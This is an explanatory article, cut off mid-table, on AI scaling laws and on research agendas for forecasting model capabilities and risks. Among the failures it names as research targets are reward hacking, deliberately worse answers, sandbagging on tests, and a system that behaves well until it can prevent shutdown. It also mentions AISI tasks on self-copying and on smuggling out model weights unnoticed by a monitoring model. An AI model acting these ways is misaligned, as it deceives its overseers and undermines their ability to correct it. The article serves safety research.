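# The science of AI scaling and its relation to evaluation: what research agendas propose

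## What is a science of scaling, and why would evaluation need one?

In artificial intelligence, scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, the amount of text it learns from, or the computation used to train and run it. Much of the progress in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has come from scaling, and part of that progress follows simple formulas called scaling laws. In *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws*, Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues define these laws as predictable relations between the performance of AI systems and design choices that can be scaled up, such as model size or dataset size.

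A science of scaling would extend scaling relations beyond error at predicting text, the quantity they fit best, to what people want to know before relying on a model, such as which tasks it can do, where it goes wrong and what harm it could cause. Evaluation, the testing of models for abilities and dangers, deals mostly with finished models. Several research agendas since 2021 have proposed joining the two, so that tests of today's models would support forecasts about later ones.

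### The basic terms

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a short word or part of a word. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called parameters, to improve its predictions of the text in the training data. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022).

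Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. A common estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. For GPT-3, the estimate is roughly 3 × 10^23 operations.

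Loss is the model's error at predicting text. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) explains the idea with the phrase "the cat jumped on the", from which a reader can infer a good deal about the next word. Suppose that word is "table". The loss on it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a model that gave "table" a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a model that gave it one tenth has a loss of 2.30. These losses are averaged over a large body of text that the model did not see in training. The average is measured in nats, and lower is better.

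A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. MMLU, for example, consists of exam questions with four answer choices each, so random guessing scores about 25%.

Capability means what a model can do, and propensity means what it tends to do. A model may have the capability to write a convincing fraudulent email but a propensity to refuse nearly everyone who asks for one. Benchmark scores depend on both. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, point out that a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability but did not pick up on what the user wanted. Safety training can also suppress an ability without removing it, in which case the benchmark wrongly indicates that the model lacks it.

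### A formula for loss

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. To the final losses they fitted this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The first term, E, corresponds to the entropy of natural text. It is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word comes next. A/N^a is the extra error of a model with only N parameters, however well trained. B/D^b is the extra error from stopping after a finite number of training steps on a finite sample of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

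For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.183 and the data term is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 2.04. Making the model ten times larger and training it on the same text lowers the size term to 0.083 and the predicted loss to 1.94. This takes ten times the training compute and raises the model's typical (geometric mean) confidence in the correct next token from about 13% to about 14%. Another tenfold increase in size would reduce the loss by less than half as much as the first.

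Kaplan and colleagues published the first well-known scaling laws for language models in 2020. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that the exponents in these laws are tiny, and that the laws mattered because they held over many orders of magnitude, so developers could use cheap small models to predict the performance of an expensive large one. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also helps developers divide a compute budget between model size and training data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. For roughly the same compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla outperformed the larger model across a wide range of tasks.

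The published constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data points from one of the original figures and refitted the formula to 240 of them. They traced the poor fit to rounding in the original paper and to a fitting program that stopped before it reached the best values. The rounding changed the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original team confirmed the problem with the fitting program. Here is the same example under both fits.

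| Constants | Parameters | E | A/N^a | B/D^b | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 7 billion | 1.690 | 0.183 | 0.163 | 2.04 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 70 billion | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 7 billion | 1.817 | 0.182 | 0.075 | 2.07 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 70 billion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The corrected fit hardly changes the gain from a larger model, but it shifts the split between the floor and the data term, which affects how best to spend a compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that minimising the formula at a fixed compute budget C makes the best ratio of tokens to parameters proportional to C^((a−b)/(a+b)). When a and b are nearly equal, the exponent is close to zero, so nearly the same ratio is best for every budget. The corrected fit gives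 about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original fit implied about 70. The constants are still imprecise. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate B at 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293.

Marin's *About Delphi* describes a suite of models that the Marin team trained at rising compute budgets with a single recipe. The team used the smaller runs to register a forecast for the largest, a model of 25 billion parameters. The forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run itself. For the suite's seven largest runs, *Meta Models* (2026) reports an average error of 0.018 nats for the team's forecast and 0.149 for an ordinary Chinchilla fit. Losses on different texts are only roughly comparable, but 0.149 is more than the whole gain from the tenfold larger model in the example above. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses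 with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the Chinchilla formula's errors grow as the compute gap to the target model widens. Loss is therefore predictable for a developer who keeps the recipe fixed and fits the forecast carefully, though people sometimes make broader claims.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

L(N, D) does not refer to any particular task. A developer can use it to forecast that the next model will predict text a little better, but not whether that model will be able to find a flaw in a bank's software.

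Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic gave the best-known statement of this contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argued that large models combine a predictable loss on a broad range of text with specific abilities, inputs and outputs that nobody can predict. They compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. Any one task is a small part of what a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text changes smoothly.

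Their main example was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. A straight line through the first two results, with model size on a logarithmic scale, would have predicted an accuracy of about a third for the largest model.

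Harms can stay hidden in the same way, because developers cannot test every input a model accepts. To show this, Ganguli and colleagues asked models of increasing size to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a use they oppose. Accuracy rose with size towards that of COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that American courts have used. Larger models also wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often, relative to white defendants. The models had not been built for this purpose, and neither trend was visible in the loss curve.

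This was the state of knowledge in early 2022. Researchers have since learned to forecast some test scores, but the contrast remains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still separates aggregate loss, which developers can predict before training, from individual capabilities, which can change too suddenly for that kind of extrapolation to work. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* attributes part of the difficulty to how benchmarks are scored. The result on a multiple-choice question depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer, as well as to the right one.

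Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use the same contrast to distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law of compute, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities emerge as loss falls. They regard the weak hypothesis as falsifiable but uninteresting by itself, since few people care about loss for its own sake. The strong hypothesis is the one that matters, but they argue that no result could refute it, because its proponents do not say which abilities will appear or when. This objection seems right about the hypothesis as they state it, because their definition of emergence includes unpredictability. But a more modest claim that names a task, a model size and an expected score in advance could be refuted, and a science of scaling would have to consist largely of such claims.

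### Why evaluators need forecasts

A test result describes one model under one set of conditions, but the decisions that depend on it usually concern a different model. A developer has to decide whether to begin a training run before there is a model to test, and has to build safeguards before knowing exactly what they must prevent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing risks as they build more capable models. Such plans, and the legal thresholds some governments have adopted, concern models that do not yet exist.

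Loss forecasts make the problem more serious. Ganguli and colleagues observed that scaling laws make it much less risky to invest in a larger model, since a developer can estimate the improvement in advance. Developers have no comparable way to estimate the dangers. Anwar and colleagues call this combination a source of risk, because developers can make progress easily while its hazards remain hard to anticipate.

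Bengio and colleagues write that governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A forecast with a known margin of error would ease this dilemma but not remove it. The forecast would also be only as good as the tests it is based on, and they warn in the same report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. If stronger models do this more, the trend in their scores will change for reasons unrelated to ability.

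### The things that can grow

"Scale" is often shorthand for training compute, but at least six quantities can grow, and they do not have the same effects.

Training compute (C) is roughly six times the number of parameters (N) multiplied by the number of training tokens (D), or C ≈ 6ND, so choosing any two fixes the third. In the years after GPT-3, a model's size was a fair guide to its strength, but it no longer is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss with a fixed amount of training compute, and that developers now train small models on far more text because small models cost less to run. Training compute is a better guide but still a rough one, because further training after the main run brings out abilities to different degrees. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites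 research that found large variance among models with similar compute for this reason.

Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering. It can grow through longer reasoning or repeated attempts at the same problem. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues study a pattern in repeated attempts. When one correct attempt is enough, the negative logarithm of the average success rate follows a power law in the number of attempts. A score is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from inference compute on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

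The harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a model that can add, and can also multiply once its instructions explain how to do so using addition. It is unclear whether the instructions revealed an ability or taught one, and the same uncertainty applies to any result that a model achieves with tools. The harness is also the hardest of the six to put on the axis of a graph, because it has no natural unit. A developer can train with ten times the compute, but nobody has defined what a harness ten times larger would be.

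Heavier use does not change a model, but it gives the model more chances to fail. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each of them had one conversation a week, and a particular dangerous failure occurred once in ten million conversations, there would be about 70 such failures a week. A test of 10,000 conversations would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching even one.

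## What do the research agendas ask for?

Between 2021 and 2026, two grant-makers, a testing organisation, a British government institute and a large group of researchers published agendas for studying how the abilities and failures of AI models change with scale. In the earliest agenda, scale mostly means the size of a model and of its training data. Later ones add inference compute, tools and further training after the main run.

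### Failures that grow with capability

The oldest agenda is the section on measuring and forecasting risks in Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021). Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, wanted ways to keep AI systems from pursuing objectives their designers did not intend. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the section with input from Beth Barnes. He asked for measurements of unexpected new abilities and of failures that could get worse as models become more capable.

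Steinhardt argued that few people want to build harmful AI, but many researchers regarded dangers such as deception by AI systems as speculative. He thought concrete examples that became more common in larger models would persuade them better than further argument. He defined a measurement as any reproducible quantity associated with a phenomenon, such as a curve of accuracy against model size. This definition excludes single anecdotes, thought experiments and methods for improving performance.

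One of the failures is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. This can happen even with human feedback, because a model can learn to produce work that only looks good to its judges. Steinhardt suggested training models on feedback from hurried crowd workers, then having more careful judges look for bad output the workers had missed. Repeating this with stronger models would show how much more attentive supervisors must become as models improve. If much stronger models need only slightly more careful supervisors, human oversight has a chance of keeping up.

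Another failure is competent misgeneralisation, in which a model keeps its abilities in an unfamiliar situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Larger models generally coped better with unfamiliar data on the benchmarks of the time, but Steinhardt did not find this sufficient evidence that scaling would solve the problem, partly because the training data might already have covered the supposedly unfamiliar cases. He asked for tests that the training data does not cover, or on which larger models do worse.

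The call also covers intent misalignment, in which a model understands a request and could answer it well but gives a worse answer. For example, a coding assistant might write a correct function when the surrounding code looks professional and a faulty one when it looks like a beginner's. The call asks how the gap between what a model can do and what it does varies between models. This gap is difficult to measure because further training that raises a model's score on a task may have taught it a new ability instead of revealing one it already had. The call therefore does not count such an improvement as evidence of misalignment.

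On unexpected abilities, Steinhardt wanted to know what determines how quickly a model goes from slightly better than a baseline to better than people. In the GPT-3 results, a fourfold increase in model size raised one translation score from 5 to 25, while a 1,750-fold increase raised accuracy on two-choice questions about everyday physics only from 65% to 85%. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, so an ability that improves as quickly as translation did could go from poor to useful from one model to the next. The call therefore asks for precursors of such abilities. For example, it asks whether anyone could have predicted from GPT-1 that GPT-2 would carry out tasks without examples.

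Open Philanthropy's first criterion for judging proposals was whether they were forward-looking. Where only anecdotes about a failure existed, any systematic study would be valuable, but one that also examined how the failure changed with model or data size would be more valuable. Applicants who proposed studying a failure outside the listed topics had to argue that it would get worse as systems improved. This is a sensible condition for a funder, since ordinary scaling will reduce some failures anyway. But it makes the funded studies an unrepresentative sample of failures, and someone who read only those studies could overestimate how many failures get worse. The call's promise to value null results would reduce this bias.

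### Better tests and better theories

By 2024 developers had begun to tie decisions about their models to tests for dangerous capabilities, so the quality of the tests mattered more. Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) argues that the tests were not ready for this role. It cites research in which small changes to a prompt's format shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A developer that lost money because a test blocked its product might challenge the decision in court, where a result that depends on prompt formatting would be hard to defend.

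Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says that evaluators in a mature field would know what a test measures, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers, and whether the result holds under other conditions and on a second run. They might offer a statistical guarantee, such as a chance below 1 in 10,000 of a bad outcome in normal use. They would also know how accurately results on current systems predict the behaviour of future ones. Such predictions depend on all the other items, because a trend across five models means little if a change of formatting could move any model's result by more than the trend itself.

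In the same post, Apollo Research also asks whether the differences between elicitation methods follow patterns like scaling laws. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model to show its full ability, for instance through better prompts or through fine-tuning, a short further round of training. Apollo Research suggests measuring this effort in FLOP (floating-point operations). A tester could then report that the best available method needed 10^10 operations to produce a certain behaviour for the first time, which would make automated searches comparable across models. But the figure would only be an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs, because somebody may later find a method that needs fewer operations.

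Apollo Research uses aviation as its example of a field that matured, with safety standards that had begun to rest on statistical analysis by the 1960s. The comparison with language models is limited because users can type anything into a model. Engineers can describe most of the conditions an aircraft must withstand with a few numbers, such as temperature, pressure and speed, and pilots can stay within those limits.

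The newsletter *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) supported the proposal but commented on its treatment of history and the danger of repeating earlier work. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) also calls for a more mature science, and criticises rapidly building static benchmarks that developers expect to be much less useful within a few months. Such short-lived benchmarks are also of little use for tracking trends over several generations of models.

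Apollo Research concentrated on the tests, while Anwar and colleagues asked what theory would have to explain. Their 2024 survey of obstacles to safe language models includes 18 questions about scale, under five headings.

| Heading | Number of questions | What they ask |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | 6 | Can one theory unite the three main explanations of power laws? What theory fits the joint growth of model size and data? How does the way models learn features affect the laws? What theory fits reinforcement learning, in which the data change during training? Does the data limit the exponents? What makes progress on a task predictable? |
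| Learned representations | 3 | As models grow, do their internal representations become more like one another's, more like people's, or more linear? |
| Limits of scaling | 3 | Which abilities can scaling alone not produce? Which current faults will it fix? When will a worsening trend reverse? |
| Emergence | 4 | What causes abrupt improvement? Can researchers break an ability down into simpler skills? How should they define emergence? Can they find measures that reveal progress earlier, and do these measures track the right ability? |
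| Laws for particular tasks | 2 | What methods would predict scores on single tasks better? What are such predictions for, and over what range must they be accurate? |

The questions about theory matter to evaluators because researchers do not agree on why scaling laws hold, so nobody knows which changes to a training recipe would break them. One explanation is that language contains a long tail of separate things to learn, from common grammar to obscure facts. Larger models learn rarer items, and each rarer item lowers the average loss by less. If that is right, the average loss can fall smoothly even while a model improves abruptly on many particular items. The other two explanations rely on the geometry of the data and on the mathematics of kernel methods, a simpler family of learning algorithms. Theory is most developed for a model of fixed size trained on increasing amounts of data,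 but developers usually increase both model size and data.

Representations are the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts. "Linear" in the table means that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these patterns. Some methods for inspecting models assume this, so if the structure changes as models grow, a method that finds signs of deception in a small model could fail on a large one.

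An ability is emergent if larger models have it, smaller models don't, and the trend across the smaller models did not predict it. Other abilities may lie above a "scale ceiling", where no amount of scaling would produce them. An evaluator who can test only small models can't tell these cases apart, because scores stay near zero in both. Trends can also mislead in inverse scaling, where larger models do worse at a task, because the decline can reverse at still larger sizes. Anwar and colleagues ask how to tell beforehand whether it will.

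The research agendas also ask how far ahead a forecast for a particular task needs to reach. Two methods they discuss had predicted accurately at only twice the resources used to fit the curve. A stricter standard from the wider literature on power laws requires a hundredfold range. A developer planning a model with ten times the compute of its last one would need a range between these two.

### Inference compute, tools and agents

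Open Philanthropy returned to the subject in early 2025 with a call on testing capabilities. It concerned "if-then commitments", under which a developer promises to take a certain step, such as pausing training until safeguards are ready, if its models reach a certain level of capability. People who disagree about the pace of progress can agree on such a promise, but it is only as reliable as the test that triggers it. The call describes current evaluations as "closer to snapshots of current model performance than guides to future development".

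In the section "Scaling trends for everything", Open Philanthropy asks how different capabilities change with model size, compute and post-training enhancements, which include fine-tuning, prompting, tools and anything else that improves performance after the main training run. It wants to know how to quantify the work that goes into these enhancements, how much each additional unit of work improves performance, and whether the gains differ between models. It also asks which advances should lead evaluators to test a released model again. Suppose an institute tests a model in January and finds that it cannot break into a company's network. If someone publishes a better harness in June, the January result no longer rules out that users could break in with the same model.

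The call also asks how capabilities relate to one another. Many important capabilities are expensive to test. If cheap tests predicted the results of expensive ones, evaluators could run the expensive ones only on the models that need them. The call asks how robust such predictions are, how they change with model size and architecture, and whether evaluators can break a dangerous capability into components and track each one. It also asks whether developers could fine-tune a model to do badly on a test for dangerous capabilities without anyone noticing, in which case the trend across models would be wrong too.

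The call credits several of its questions to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before and after release. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) includes a plan to predict the capabilities of new models before anyone evaluates them, using the models' attributes and results from earlier evaluations. A key focus is the effect of inference compute, especially on long tasks for agents, which are models that carry out many steps with little supervision.

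Evaluations of this kind are complex and produce little data. The AI Security Institute is therefore exploring hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate each result partly from the results of related AI models and tasks. For example, if an AI model has attempted a hard hacking task only three times, the estimate of its success rate can also draw on its record on easier hacking tasks and on the records of other AI models. This makes better use of scarce data, but it relies on the new AI model resembling earlier ones, which is least true when the new one has an unexpected ability.

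The institute already breaks some dangerous capabilities into components. To test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, the institute divided that capability into smaller ones and wrote 50 tasks to cover them. In one of its evaluations, a model must smuggle out an AI model's parameters while completing a legitimate job, without another model noticing. The agenda also includes planned work on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test. A model might underperform when it recognises the test, or it might misbehave too rarely for a small sample to catch.

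Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, which sets out the philanthropic organisation's research priorities for 2026, asks for "safety scaling laws" that describe how properties such as autonomy, effective time horizon and capability uplift change with model size, inference compute and the harness. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Uplift is how much a model improves what people can do. Because autonomy, time horizon and uplift are all abilities, laws for them would help to show how much harm a model could do, but not how likely it is to do any.

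In a separate question about likelihood, Schmidt Sciences asks which signals best predict later misbehaviour under realistic conditions. The signals it suggests include records of the model's training, diagnostics of its internal representations, its capability profile and patterns in its test results. It also asks whether there are predictable phase transitions, or points at which a risk jumps. Elsewhere in the agenda, it asks for estimates of the probability of failures so rare that they may never appear in a test.

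The same agenda covers safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. One of its questions is what argument would justify relying on a test outside the setting where researchers checked it. Forecasters face this problem with every new generation of models, because they can only have checked their tests on earlier ones. In July 2026, Apollo Research proposed making outside assessments of training runs a standard part of AI safety. Assessors with access to training runs might see some of the signals on Schmidt Sciences' list before the model is finished.

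### Common aims and changing variables

The table sets the agendas side by side.

| Agenda | What should researchers measure? | As what changes? | For what purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Reward hacking, misgeneralisation, intent misalignment, unexpected abilities | Model size, data, quality of supervision | To show which risks are real and direct work on them |
| Apollo Research, 2024 | Reliability of tests, accuracy of predictions about future systems | Elicitation method and effort | To make tests fit for high-stakes decisions and law |
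| Anwar and colleagues, 2024 | Task scores, emergence, internal representations, lasting faults | Parameters, data, training compute | To anticipate abilities and their risks |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Capabilities and the relations between them | Model size, compute, post-training enhancements | To support if-then commitments and other rules |
| AI Security Institute, 2025 | Capabilities of models not yet tested | Model attributes, inference compute | To inform governments and developers |
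| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Autonomy, time horizon, uplift, signals of later misbehaviour | Model size, inference compute, harness | To give early warning and support safety cases |

All six documents ask for evidence that would support claims about models or conditions not yet tested. Most also seek something simpler that changes before the ability or failure of interest does. Steinhardt called for precursors, and the later agendas discuss component skills, cheaper tests and early signals. Such indicators would be very useful if an ability's components improve smoothly while the ability itself seems to appear suddenly. But Anwar and colleagues caution that researchers are unlikely to have an accurate breakdown of several important abilities into components.

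The variables in the agendas changed as model size became a poorer guide to a model's strength, and the newer ones are harder to measure. Testers can count inference compute in tokens or operations, but they have no unit for a harness or for the skill of the person who designs it. Apollo Research suggests counting FLOP, which works for an automated search but not for human ingenuity. Researchers therefore need to answer the 2025 call's question about how to quantify elicitation and tool-building before many of the others. Until they do, they can compare two harnesses but cannot fit a curve through them.

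The 2021 call is mostly about propensities, such as the tendency to deceive a hurried judge, whereas the 2025 call and the AI Security Institute's plans for forecasting are mostly about capabilities, probably because developers' commitments refer to levels of capability. Schmidt Sciences asks about both. A developer can use a capability forecast to decide when to have safeguards ready, but deciding whether to trust a model with unsupervised work also requires a forecast of its propensities.

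Funding for this research has been modest by the standards of AI development. Steinhardt thought in 2021 that measuring and forecasting risks could use $10 million or more. Grants under the 2025 call were expected to range from $200,000 to $5 million. A November 2023 call funded benchmarks of AI agents. According to Open Philanthropy, British and American government institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release with some of these benchmarks, including Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and LAB-Bench, which covers skills for biology research. These benchmarks test finished models, however, and the 2025 call treats prediction as an unsolved problem.

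### Can researchers measure a risk that has not arrived?

Many of the worst outcomes these agendas mention have never happened, so it is reasonable to doubt that anyone can measure them in advance. Steinhardt considered this objection in 2021. Reward hacking might stay under control until AI systems become clever enough to fool people consistently, with few warnings before that point. A misaligned system might do what people want because it expects them to shut it off otherwise, then stop once it has the resources to prevent a shutdown. The rarest disasters also tend to break with past trends, as the financial crisis of 2008 did.

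He replied to the first two worries that researchers can create similar situations on a small scale. For example, a crowd worker with too little time may compare to a present-day model as a careful expert will to a future one. He added that measurement can also warn people not to rely on a trend, because it can reveal sudden changes like those researchers had already found in AI systems. As for rare disasters, he argued that systematic measurement had done better than the alternatives. Most polls showed a close US presidential race in 2016, when most pundits had dismissed Donald Trump's chances. By December 2005, subprime mortgages issued only six months earlier already had unusually high rates of missed payments.

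This reply works best for reward hacking, where experimenters can vary the judge's skill and see which hacks go undetected. It is less convincing for a system that behaves well for strategic reasons. Such a system would give the same results as a trustworthy one in a test they both recognised, so a record of good behaviour would not distinguish them. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Security Institute both treat this as an open research problem. The historical examples are also weaker than they look. Steinhardt chose events whose outcomes he knew, and they do not show how many equally alarming figures turned out to be false alarms. A forecaster would need to know how many warnings came true and how many did not to decide how much weight a warning deserves.

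### Does research on scaling also speed up AI?

A different objection is that the research, if it succeeds, would help developers build stronger models sooner. Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula is a precedent, since it helps developers get a better model from the same compute.

Several of the agendas' questions could have the same double use. One question in the 2025 call is about the returns on different post-training enhancements, which developers would also want to know. The AI Security Institute builds agents to find the upper limit of what models can do, and it reported in its agenda that its agent had the best results on Cybench at the time. Benchmarks can also become targets for training, so Open Philanthropy asks for guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous capabilities into targets for optimisation.

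One answer is that research on the dangers would do more to help society prepare than to speed up development, because overall progress is already easier to forecast than its dangers, as Anwar and colleagues point out. This is plausible for forecasts of failures but less so for forecasts of abilities, because a developer who knew which abilities a training run would produce could also use its compute more effectively.

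Funders and institutes can limit the problem through what they choose to support and publish. The 2021 call excluded methods for improving performance from its definition of measurement. The AI Security Institute withholds some of its methods because its work is sensitive, but outsiders then cannot check forecasts made with those methods. The objection therefore applies most strongly to published curves for elicitation and post-training enhancements, and less to studies of how reward hacking or rare failures change with scale. Even those studies have some commercial value, because a model that does not exploit flaws in its objective is also a more useful product.

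## How well can test scores be predicted from smaller models?

Developers can forecast loss, but the research agendas call for forecasts of what a model will be able to do. To predict a test score, a developer can train a series of small models of increasing size, called a model ladder, and fit two curves to the results. The first curve relates loss to training compute, and the second relates the score on a particular test to loss. The developer uses the first curve to predict the planned model's loss and the second to convert that loss into a score.

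Forecasts of test scores, by this method and by others, have been off by between 0.5 and 88 percentage points. They tend to be accurate when the planned model needs less than ten times the compute of the largest model in the ladder and the smaller models can already do part of the test. They are inaccurate when the smaller models score near zero.

### Early forecasts

In an early forecast, described in the GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI predicted test performance without predicting loss first. It fitted a power law to the coding results of smaller models and used it to forecast GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems marked automatically by running the code. The smaller models had used up to 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4. The forecast was accurate, but it left out the 15 hardest problems. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting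 the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, also note that performance on single problems could get worse with scale even when the average improved smoothly.

Bhagia and colleagues used both steps in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). Their ladder of small models took about 1% of the compute of the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models whose scores they wanted to forecast. Their forecasts came within two points of the actual scores on four multiple-choice tests. Instead of loss on general text, they used the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. It is less clear what to use for a test like HumanEval, where a model has to write a program and many different programs would be correct.

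### How a small error in loss becomes a large error in the score

The second curve is often S-shaped, because scores start near the level of random guessing and cannot rise above 100%. One version is:

score = f + (1 − f) / (1 + exp(k(L − m)))

L is the loss and f is the score from guessing. A model with loss m scores halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and k sets how steep the curve is.

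On a test with four answer choices, f = 0.25. If m = 1.95 and k = 20, a model with a loss of 1.94 would score 66%. The table shows what happens if the developer knows the second curve perfectly but forecasts too high a loss. The curve is invented, but the errors come from Delphi, the Marin team's ladder. One is the 0.2% error for Delphi's largest model, or about 0.004 here. The other two are the average errors that *Meta Models* reports for the team's forecasts and for an ordinary Chinchilla fit.

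| Error in loss (nats) | Forecast loss | Forecast score | Error in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.940 | 66.2% | 0 |
| 0.004 | 1.944 | 64.7% | 1.5 points |
| 0.018 | 1.958 | 59.5% | 6.7 points |
| 0.149 | 2.089 | 29.4% | 36.9 points |

An error of less than 1% in the loss therefore becomes an error of nearly seven points in the score. The error is multiplied by the slope of the S-curve, which is greatest at the midpoint, where it equals (1 − f)k/4. Here that is 3.75, so each error of 0.01 nats changes the predicted score by almost four points. On the flat part of the curve, at a loss of 2.3, an error of 0.018 would change the score by less than a tenth of a point. This is a problem for evaluators, because a test that separates one generation of models from the next must have a steep curve between them, and a steep curve magnifies errors in the loss.

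Errors in the first step, predicting loss, also grow as the forecast extends to larger amounts of compute. *Meta Models* forecast Delphi's losses from runs of up to 3 × 10^20 operations, using TabPFN, a general-purpose program for predicting values in tables of data. The average error was 0.005 nats at about three times that compute, 0.006 at 33 times and 0.032 at 333 times. On the curve above, an error of 0.032 would shift the score by about 12 points.

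A developer may not notice this uncertainty, because a fitting program returns a single curve. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published ladders, including Delphi, and searched for other values of the Chinchilla formula's five constants that fit the data at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. At 300 times the largest compute in each ladder, the highest and lowest of these curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. Part of this gap arose because fitting programs stopped short of the best answer, but better programs would not remove all of it. On artificial data, the estimates from two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

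The accuracy of predictions also depends on how carefully the developer tunes the small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss curves to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on a model with 268 million. That model was about eight times the size of the largest one in the fit, which means roughly 60 times the compute if the training data grow in proportion. The researchers varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, they could not see a reliable scaling law. With 64 they could see an imprecise one, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so poor tuning makes the losses of the smallest models misleading.

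Even with well-tuned ladders, independent estimates of the same law agreed near the data but diverged further from it. The researchers made several estimates, each from 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The estimates diverged because each implied a different value for E, the loss that no amount of scaling removes. This uncertainty affected a comparison of two model designs that place normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a model in a stable range, in different positions. The fitted laws predicted that one design would overtake the other beyond the tested sizes if each had its own E, but not if they shared one.

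Errors in the second curve add to these. The curve is hard to fit if every model in the ladder scores close to chance. In the four-choice example, a model with a loss of 2.2 would score 25.5%, and guessing would score 25%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score by about 1.4 points (one standard error), so the developer could not tell that model from one that guesses. Many different values of m and k would fit such scores equally well.

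### Why wrong answers matter

Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, because a model's score depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. The evaluator starts with the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, which is the quantity closest to loss, and converts it back to a probability. The evaluator then divides this by the total probability of the listed answers to get the correct answer's share. The model gets the mark if the correct answer has the largest share.

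The first two quantities depend only on the correct answer, but the share and the mark also depend on which wrong answers the test's author chose. Here is an invented question with four choices.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 4% | 8% |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong answer | 2% | 10% |
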